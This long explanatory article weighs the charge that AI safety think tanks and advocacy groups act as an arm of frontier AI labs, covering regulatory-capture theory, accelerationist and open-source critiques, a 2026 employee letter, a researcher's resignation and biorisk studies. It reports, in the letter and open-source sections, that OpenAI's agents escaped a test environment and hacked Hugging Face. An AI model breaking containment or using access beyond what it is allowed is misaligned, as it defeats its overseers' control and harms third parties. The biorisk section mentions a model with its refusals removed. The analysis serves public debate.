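# Are AI safety think tanks an arm of the frontier AI companies? The charge of regulatory capture and the evidence

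## The groups, the companies and the meaning of regulatory capture

AI safety think tanks are non-profits that study advanced AI and advise governments on how to prevent severe harm from it, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, large cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI systems. Advocacy groups, fellowship programmes and testing organisations share this concern and often have the same donors. The concern centres on the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

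Since 2023, critics from three camps have charged that these safety groups serve the labs. Accelerationists, who want fast AI development with few rules, argue that safety laws would shelter the largest labs from competition. Open-source advocates argue that the same laws would most burden people who build or use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. AI ethics scholars argue that talk of catastrophe distracts lawmakers from harm the labs' products already cause. All three camps allege regulatory capture, which means that regulation serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public.

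### Kinds of safety group

Research institutes publish reports and brief officials. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University treats AI mainly as a national security issue, so severe accidents are only part of its work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford University, studies how governments and companies might manage the most capable models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) began publishing in September 2023, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, an article on the news site Semafor (Matsakis, 2023). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) does legal research. A recent essay by two of its staff, announced by LawAI as *Radical Optionality*, starts from the worry that too much regulation could stifle innovation and too little could endanger the public.

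Advocacy groups try to get particular laws passed. Encode grew out of a student campaign. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies for the aims of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Matsakis found a job listing in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said it meant to become "one of the major players influencing AI policy".

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. METR tests what AI models can do without human help, and much of that work depends on access that the labs grant. A lobbyist, a fellow on a senator's staff and a tester inside a lab are open to influence in different ways, so a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

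Matsakis traced most of the new Washington groups to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and several to one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She placed them in one "broad ideological tradition" and thought its main concern should not be the main focus of AI policy.

### Theories of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its classic form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase in the article. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He asked why American oil refiners had sought import quotas, which cost the country $5 billion a year or more, when $2.5 billion in cash would have suited them equally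 well. His answer was that refiners would have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, while control over entry keeps the gain with existing firms. In business, this protection from rivals is now called a moat.

An essay in ProMarket on the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming as its first weakness, mainly citing the sentence that says regulation is "as a rule" acquired by the industry. Stigler's data also complicate the popular version of his theory. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent, because small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market. Critics of AI safety laws usually allege that the biggest firms win at the expense of smaller ones. Stigler's theory predicts that an industry will use the state against outsiders, but not that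 the biggest firms will always win within the industry.

That allegation rests more on a related idea, raising rivals' costs. A firm can gain from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its competitors more. Stigler's article gives an example from the 1930s, when Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they competed with the railway by serving two or more stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A rule can also favour some firms when it treats them all alike. If a safety audit costs every company $5 million, that is 0.05 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with $10 billion and half for a start-up with $10 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two real examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: proof of safety and efficacy for new drugs, which large firms can afford far better than small innovators,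 and the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. Peltzman allowed that such rules may still do good on balance, so a rule that protects incumbents can also protect the public.

Bruce Yandle, a former executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, added moral campaigners to this account. In the example that gives his *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) its title, Baptists want limits on the sale of alcohol because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers want the same limits because illegal sales then pay better. The bootleggers profit from a law that the Baptists justify in public, and the two groups need never meet. R Street, a free-market think tank that is wary of AI regulation, casts "AI safety advocates" as the Baptists. The comparison implies that the advocates are sincere, and it leaves open whether the regulation is good, since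 limits on alcohol may be sound policy even if bootleggers profit from them.

In 2013 the legal scholar James Kwak described how financial regulators had come to see the world as bankers did, through a shared sense of identity, personal networks and deference to people of high status. This cultural capture requires no bribes or deals with lobbyists, and the idea also applies to safety groups and evaluators. If their staff share friends, training and assumptions with the labs' staff, they may reach the same conclusions without being told to, and this influence will not appear in records of payments.

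### Why AI might be prone to capture, and in which direction

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf calls for caution about AI safety rules. He writes that the public and many researchers want such rules, but that powerful organisations could use them to enrich themselves unjustly, and that few authors had described this danger in detail. He names three features that make the industry susceptible to capture: rapid innovation, an information gap between companies and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

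Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Metcalf to explain how the features work together. An agency struggles to hire specialists at government salaries. Even with specialists, it doesn't know how companies deploy and adjust their systems, and by the time it finds out, the technology has changed. So it asks the companies, which describe the problem in terms that favour rules they can already meet. They may also offer their own internal procedures as "best practices" that rivals with less money or a different design struggle to copy. Dickinson opposes technology-specific laws in general, so he has a reason to stress this danger. His argument also doesn't fully support his position, because companies that supply an agency's facts can persuade it to drop a rule as easily as to adopt one.

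Interviews with policy experts suggest that companies push for less regulation more often than for more. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad law that industry did not cause is therefore not capture, nor is a good law that a company supported. In January and February 2024, the team interviewed 17 congressional staff, academics, grant-makers and policy experts, none of whom worked at a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The team showed each interviewee a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

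| Channel | Interviews naming it (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, in private or at dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power shape what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models or release only favourable ones |
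| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' technical or social standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored content or co-host media events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies and investors give campaign money, or favours such as speaking engagements |

Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said the labs had no market position to defend because they had not yet commercialised their products, which they have since done. The other thought legal barriers to entry hardly mattered compared with "billion-dollar training runs". Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying it is while the debate is still going on. They also question the sincerity of some accusations, particularly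 those that serve the interests of the companies making them, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among others.

The study records the opinions of a small, non-random sample about companies' conduct, at a time when no general-purpose AI regulation was in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union. It also has close ties to think tanks, the kind of group accused of serving the companies. The lead author was a fellow at RAND, a think tank that works on AI policy, and gifts from RAND's supporters funded the work. Eight of the 17 interviews were with people at think tanks, who might be slow to see capture in their colleagues' proposals.

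Birhane, Angius and colleagues, who are severe critics of the large AI companies and have no such ties, found a similar pattern using a different method. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), they sorted the tactics of capture into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest forbids it. All three are arguments against regulation, and none is a warning of catastrophe. The count depends on what journalists chose to cover, and the team say it does not measure how much capture occurs. Still, neither study supports the assumption that capture in AI policy must mean too much safety law.

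### Three claims and what would test them

The charge that safety groups are an arm of the labs combines three claims, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others. The control claim is that labs or their investors direct what the groups say. The benefit claim is that the groups' proposals help large labs, whatever the groups intend. The framing claim is that the groups' focus on catastrophe draws attention and legislation away from harms the labs cause now.

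If the control claim were true, much of the groups' funding should come from the labs or from people with large holdings in them. The groups should shift their positions when their funders' interests shift and go easy on their funders' conduct, and groups that don't should lose their grants. Public opposition to a lab on something that costs it money would count against control, but only if the group's funding is tied to that lab. For example, a group whose donors hold shares in Anthropic does little to show its independence by attacking OpenAI.

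Agreement between donor and group is weak evidence either way. A former congressional staffer, one of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, observed that industry can support people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs" instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Three other experts thought that think tanks were open to the same influence as universities. Selective funding of this kind tilts the debate even when every author is honest, because people with less convenient opinions go unfunded. This is a subtler charge than control, and testing it would require knowing which groups sought money and failed to get it. Wei and colleagues propose independent funding for expertise outside industry as a remedy. Safety groups could be part of that remedy if their money is independent.

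The benefit claim is Yandle's story, with the groups as Baptists, and it can be tested without evidence about their funding, by looking at the rules themselves and who wants them. If the claim is right, the costs of a proposed law should fall more heavily on start-ups and open-weight developers than on the labs, its requirements should resemble what the labs already do, and the labs should spend money and effort on getting it passed. A law that applied only to the labs, for instance through a compute threshold that exempts anyone who trains smaller models, would do little to protect them from competitors. Sustained lobbying by the labs against the groups' bills would also be strong evidence against the claim, since companies seldom fight a rule that they expect to profit from.

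Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so lobbying records and requested amendments deserve more weight than press statements. A lab's support for a law also doesn't prove that the lab gains from it. The lab may accept a mild law to head off a harsher one, or back a state bill while hoping for preemption, in which a weaker federal statute overrides state law. The labs also compete with one another, so a rule could favour the lab that had already paid for the required safeguards and hurt the others. That would be a real benefit, though a narrower one than the critics allege.

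The framing claim is the hardest to test, because it compares the laws that exist with laws that might have existed. Its supporters can point to agenda-setting as a plausible mechanism. Wei's experts named this channel most often, and one of them, an AI ethics researcher, complained that a fixation on text and image generators lets police, military and surveillance uses escape notice. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) adds that technologies which companies present as improving safety, privacy or fairness can also help them avoid existing rules or shape future ones. But both observations are about the companies, while the claim is about the groups. The claim would gain support if legislatures that took up catastrophic risk dropped bills on discrimination, privacy or labour, or if safety groups opposed such bills or kept silent about them while the labs welcomed the shift in attention.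 It would lose support if the same legislatures passed both kinds of law, if safety groups campaigned for protections against present harms, or if the labs resisted laws on catastrophic risk as hard as they resisted other laws.

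## The accelerationist charge

Accelerationists join the control claim and the benefit claim in one argument about money and fear. In its fullest form it runs roughly like this:

1. A few rich donors own shares in frontier labs, above all in Anthropic, and also pay for most of the groups that warn of AI catastrophe.
2. The groups alarm journalists, voters and officials.
3. Alarmed officials want developers to obtain a licence or pass an audit before they release a model.
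4. Large labs can afford the lawyers, the audits and the delay. Start-ups can't, so the rules become a moat.
5. People from the same groups then staff or advise the regulator.

Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, published the whole argument on Townhall in September 2026. He added that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written nearly all of it at his request. Claude got at least one fact wrong. The column says Dustin Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Salon (2024) reported that Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, led it. Both men invested early and both fund safety groups, so the error doesn't undermine the argument.

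The column's best point is that a company seeking protection from competitors would ask for audits, which have a fixed cost, and keep quiet about liability, which grows with the harm its product does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just called for transparency rules and outside audits without mentioning product liability. An omission from one essay is weak evidence of what Anthropic would accept, but the distinction between audits and liability is useful for judging bills.

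The argument depends mostly on the claim that the costs of complying with licences and audits hurt start-ups more than labs. If they don't, the donors have spent large sums to burden a company they partly own. The claim about staffing the regulator is a forecast, because Congress has not created the agency.

### From Andreessen to Sacks

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen popularised the charge in June 2023 with his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", which applied Yandle's story to AI in a section on "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023). His bootleggers were large technology companies, which he said stood to earn more inside a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors protected from new startup and open source competition" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). He wanted these companies to build AI as fast as they could, but he did not want governments to let them "achieve regulatory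 capture" (The Decoder, *Will AI save the world?*). A month later he repeated the comparison on a podcast that his firm sponsors (Fortune, 2023).

That firm, a16z, has since made the argument against advocacy groups. It describes them as a mixture of idealists and opportunists whose work often entrenches incumbents, and gives this as its reason for building its own political programme. The firm invests in start-ups, so it would lose money if safety laws held them back.

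In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, made the charge against one lab, Anthropic. Replying to a post by its co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

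Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought this line was convenient for accelerationists and some of Anthropic's rivals. Drawing on long experience of corporate spin, he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". A journalist's impression is weak evidence, and sincerity wouldn't rule out regulatory capture anyway, because Yandle's Baptists are sincere too. Albergotti also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but still objects to the company. Shapira thinks a safety-minded lab that builds AI makes it acceptable for anyone to build it.

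Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and the media, brought the donors into the argument. In *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's "AI panic", she put effective altruist funding for work on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy. She left out grants for work on labour, fairness, privacy and disinformation. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that by November 2025 her total had passed $1 billion and she had mapped hundreds of organisations. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the movement was "top down" and had no real grassroots. Sacks cited her research that month when he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI.

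Her figures show that a few donors dominate the field, and the groups' own grant records confirm this. But the billion-dollar total includes money for studying the risks as well as for campaigning about them, so not all of it paid for persuasion. Her dates also weaken the simplest version of the charge, because the grants began in 2014 and Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021. The donors can't have begun giving in order to help Anthropic, though a stake in the company might since have given them another reason to continue.

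Sacks cited a poll as proof that "propaganda money" had worked. In it, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll can't isolate the effect of effective altruist grants, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wants its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suppose. He added that people mostly worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which were not the donors' main concerns.

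Sacks changed the charge in March 2026. On *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's consent to release a model or sell AI chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign site that shares his view of Anthropic, reported that he acknowledged Anthropic's motive might be ideological. He still called the result regulatory capture, because it "creates moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome". This version keeps the benefit claim but drops the control claim, and evidence of Anthropic's good faith can't refute it. To support it, Sacks would need to show that particular rules would keep newcomers out, but in these remarks he only asserted that they would.

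Sacks returned to the subject in August, after the investor Gavin Baker claimed on the same podcast, at second hand, that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. Sacks said that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers, and that models would wait for approval while China raced ahead. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) also reported Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier labs and favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. Whether those exemptions work depends on the text of the bills, and Amodei had his own reason to defend them, since Anthropic was preparing to go public.

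Kahn sided with Amodei. He acknowledged that large restaurant chains cope with food safety rules more easily than small cafés do, but pointed out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a counterexample to the claim that regulation always ends competition, though it is weaker evidence about frontier AI, where the cost of training already keeps most newcomers out.

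Sacks has interests as an investor and a campaigner. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April he had launched an AI super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections. In September, Amodei proposed that the labs slow down together and give outside evaluators such as METR desks in their offices. Sacks replied that the labs wanted to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and denied that METR was independent.

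### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Since the summer of 2026, some critics have alleged a concerted campaign. The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, claims to have found evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a compulsory slowdown. It says they exploited a hacking incident, an open letter and a resignation. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

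The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week later. According to Notebookcheck, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signatories wanted the means to slow development if that became necessary. The Review therefore overstates the request when it describes the letter as a call for the government to slow AI down.

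All the signatories worked at frontier AI companies. A copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200. Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and Meta's chief scientist.

Two non-profits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, organised the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies once it was public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. This is evidence that a lab cooperated with the safety groups, but not that it controlled them. The critics' theory about donors also centres on Anthropic, not OpenAI.

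The Review's case for premeditation depends on weaker links. It traces Guidelight's Page Hedley to effective altruism through an old forum account, a conference talk and a job at a grant-maker. His colleague Steven Adler gave money in April to a political committee that, by the Review's account, Anthropic largely funds through another organisation. Encode has received grants from two funders connected to Tallinn. For METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, the Review cites a marriage, a former house-share and a past romance. It also notes that Anthropic ranks among the top contributors to two congressmen who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but that would link a lab to legislators without involving a safety group.

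If all these details are correct, they show that many of the people know one another and apply to the same donors, but not that anyone planned the sequence of events. The Review offers no evidence that effective altruists caused the hacking incident, and campaigners reacting quickly to news would look much the same as campaigners following a plan. The pattern fits Kwak's cultural capture better than it fits a plot.

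Another difference is that Sacks describes a lab using public fear, and the groups that spread it, to shut out competitors, while the Review describes a movement using the labs' staff and executives to bring about a slowdown. If the Review is right, the movement has captured the companies, which is almost the reverse of the claim that safety groups are an arm of the labs.

A better argument against the letter does not assume hidden coordination. In *Follow the Power*, the commentator who writes as amuse objects that whoever controls a pause also decides when everyone else may resume work. Companies already in the lead might welcome that arrangement even if they lost something by it.

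### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His post reached more than 100 million views within about a day.

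The hosts of *All-In* suspected an orchestrated operation. One speaker in the discussion complained that Coxon had produced no data or documents that the public lacked, according to the French translation in Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026). Coxon would agree, since he rejects the label of whistleblower and said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He warned instead about what competition might lead the labs to do.

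The allegations of coordination vary considerably in quality. The most damaging comes from the news site Pirate Wires, and Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* brought the site's findings to a wider public.

| Allegation | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The press knew in advance | The *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before Coxon's post | Documented |
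| Safety groups spread the post | People from Encode, the AI Policy Network and the AI Futures Project shared it within 15 minutes | Documented |
| Those groups have a common funder | amuse lists 2025 grant recommendations from Tallinn's fund of $516,000 for Encode and over $2 million for AI Futures | Documented for these two; the third sum listed is for the AI Policy Institute, and amuse doesn't explain its relation to the AI Policy Network |
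| A public relations firm booked interviews | Pirate Wires cites two people familiar with the matter and an email from the firm | Reported, with no reply from Coxon or the firm |
| Coxon joined Anthropic already planning to leave | A 2021 fellowship at a London college of "political technology" and a 2022 scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation | Inferred from his past |
| Tallinn or Anthropic directed the campaign | Shared funding and Tallinn's stake in Anthropic | Inferred from shared donors |

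Coxon's own account supports part of this. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he decided on his own to leave and then took advice from friends and people in AI safety. But when a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he answered "Not at all". That answer is hard to reconcile with the Pirate Wires report and gives critics a fair reason to distrust his description of the launch, though it has no bearing on whether his warning is true. The firm does not work for one camp alone. Its clients have included Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction.

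Even writers who believe there was a campaign do not make the last two allegations. "No document shows Tallinn directing a post," amuse concedes, adding that the fellowship and the scholarship are consistent with either account. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) thinks that an organised movement planned the publicity and that Coxon belonged to it before he worked at a lab. But he finds Coxon's alarm sincere, and he calls the exact figure reported for the scholarship, $20,159, online gossip.

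Anthropic had little to gain from the episode. Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI, which he also attacked. Erickson's column mentions a CNBC report that Anthropic's share-sale filing would list the backlash against AI as a business risk, which gives the company little reason to stage one.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, answers the charge of marketing more generally. He says that the labs discourage current employees from discussing extinction risk, mostly through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that companies trying to profit from fear would not do this, and that worried employees would not have to resign to speak. Mowshowitz is a partisan who endorsed the employee letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the evidence for his claim is mixed.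 Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and said that the company had no plan yet. Hundreds of employees had also signed the July letter under their own names, although the 267 anonymous signatures suggest that others felt less free to do so.

The critics have a stronger case when they say that alarm creates demand for regulation. Mowshowitz quotes the data analyst David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week that September as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. In the same results, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so Adelstein's remark that people worry about other things no longer holds. But alarm does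 not reliably produce the rules that a large lab would choose. Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill five days before the resignation, and he cited Coxon in support of it the morning after. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place, which would halt the most important work at Anthropic and every other lab.

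## The open-source charge

Accelerationists fear that safety laws would be too expensive for start-ups. A company that publishes its model's weights would find some of these laws impossible to obey. A closed lab runs its model on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or switch the model off. Once weights are public, anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machine and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The publisher can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. If a law requires monitoring or a shutdown on request, the company can be sure of complying only if it doesn't publish the weights.

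Safety groups base their argument on the same fact. Many of the specialised AI tools biologists use are open and lack guardrails, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* warns that nobody can withdraw a dangerous capability once it is online.

Open models also compete with the closed labs on price. Any company with servers can offer an open model, and competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. A closed lab has to recover the cost of training from what it charges, so it would gain from a rule that removed open models from the market, whether or not it had asked for one.

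### The case in 2023

On 29 October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture. In the post, a reply to Max Tegmark, president of the safety group the Future of Life Institute, LeCun wrote that Tegmark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research, as reproduced by DailyAI. He thus accused the labs of self-interest and the safety advocates of helping them, perhaps unwittingly, as in Yandle's story. He predicted that without open models a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet".

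Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, made a stronger claim about motive in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review*. LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reports him as saying that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore spreading fear of extinction, which had become "a weapon for lobbyists". SiliconANGLE (2023) adds that he mainly objected to licensing and favoured "thoughtful regulation". Ng's venture firm, AI Fund, builds start-ups, which benefit from cheap models.

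The labs' commercial interest can't explain all the opposition to open models. In Fortune (2023), Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a longtime critic of Meta's social networks, called it "completely irresponsible" to release such models without guardrails.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, had made the most detailed case that July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a response to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. The white paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing as a way to enforce them. Howard pointed out that many of its authors had ties to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors. The lead author worked at GovAI, so in this case a safety group and lab employees did support the same proposal.

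Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, any more than they could for a computer or a pen. A regulator that demands such a guarantee will let the public use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, while a few companies keep the full model. Those companies can study the model, retrain it and use it to build better ones, so their lead grows. If AI becomes as powerful as safety groups expect, this lead will give them political power. Outsiders will then have strong reasons to steal the weights or seek seats on the licensing board. Howard would instead regulate uses, by holding people liable for harmful applications and requiring them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

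His warning about concentrated power doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He is less convincing when he says that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, with no customer involved. Liability after the fact is also a poor deterrent to someone planning a mass killing.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published two days after LeCun's post, was more moderate. It acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones, and called the belief that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power. More than 1,800 people signed it. LeCun, Ng, the head of the French AI company Mistral and an a16z partner had commercial reasons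 to sign. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, Abeba Birhane and Joy Buolamwini, who are among the industry's harshest critics, signed too. In March 2024 Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology again urged Washington to use "great caution" in regulating the publication of open models.

### Bioweapons and marginal risk

The argument for restricting open models has relied heavily on the risk of biological weapons. GovAI's *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) argues that some future models will be too dangerous to publish. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn followed up every citation on biological weapons that he could find in that paper. He asked whether a model gives people information they could not easily get elsewhere, and whether a lack of information is what stops them from making a weapon. If the main obstacle is laboratory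 skill or materials, a better-informed attacker is only slightly more dangerous.

He concluded that none of the sources gave good evidence on either question. Anthropic reported that experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models and saw a small but growing risk, but it did not publish the data. Other papers only speculated. The experiment that policy papers cited most often came from a team that included staff of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Students without graduate training in science used chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots named four candidate viruses and described ways to obtain them. No comparison group tried the same task with a search engine. A later experiment, with an open Meta model whose refusals the researchers had removed, also lacked such a group.

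1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which cited the student experiment, and at least $5 million to GovAI. He suggested that the funder had either made an honest mistake in paying for experiments that could not answer the question, or bought citations to support a policy it already favoured.

Among other objections, readers pointed out that GovAI had not proposed to ban existing models, as a footnote in its paper said. The paper asked developers to assess the risks and to withhold a model if these outweighed the benefits. An author of the second SecureBio paper conceded that a search-engine comparison, which the team had considered and decided against, would have made the study more rigorous. The author also conceded that the study did not show that current open models increased the risk,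 but stood by the warning about future models because a language model works like a cheap expert tutor. The author asked whether sceptics would bet that such models would have almost no effect on drug research within ten years. 1a3orn doubted that a tutor in weapons would help much more than a tutor in ordinary biotechnology, which closed models already provide.

An employee of another research group with an Open Philanthropy grant knew of only one case in which the funder had asked that group for particular work. The employee added that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute of a researcher whom 1a3orn cited in support of his own view. These replies are evidence against direct control, but not against selective funding. One participant in the debate thought it quite possible that within two years governments would ban open models more capable than GPT-4. The United States did not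 ban them, and many such models are now available.

In February 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned 1a3orn's first question into a general method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that regulators should look at marginal risk, the extra risk that an open model creates beyond what people can already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. To estimate it, a researcher has to name the threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then show what risk the open model adds and how hard that added risk would be to defend against. The team applied this test to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had skipped some steps, so the research could not show how large the marginal risk was. Several of them had signed the Mozilla statement, but a study that uses their test can find a large marginal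 risk as well as a small one.

Better experiments followed. In January 2024 RAND published a study in which some teams used only the internet to plan a biological attack and others also used a language model. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. RAND had also received Open Philanthropy money, which counts against 1a3orn's suspicion that the funder paid only for alarming results. In 2026 the research group Active Site reported a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI help completed the core sequence, compared with nearly 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

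These results support the critics about the models tested, which for Active Site were those available in mid-2025. They don't show what a later model would add, and if a government waits for proof, the model may already be public. In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to restrict open weights, but recommended that the government monitor the risk and be ready to act.

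### What the bills required

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group focused on safety, proposed the licensing regime that Ng and Howard feared. Its model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, would have created a federal agency, required developers of the most capable systems to obtain permits, and given the agency emergency powers to stop dangerous work. A permit system could keep the strongest open models off the market even without a clause against them, because officials have good reason to refuse a release that can't be undone. The bill never became law.

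California's SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode co-sponsored, did not require a licence, but two clauses in the version Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 posed a serious problem for open weights. The first required the developer of a covered model, broadly one trained with more than 10^26 operations, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model, including all copies and derivatives. The second counted a modified copy as a derivative however much someone else had changed it. A developer that released its weights could therefore have been answerable for a version that a stranger had retrained and that it could not shut down.

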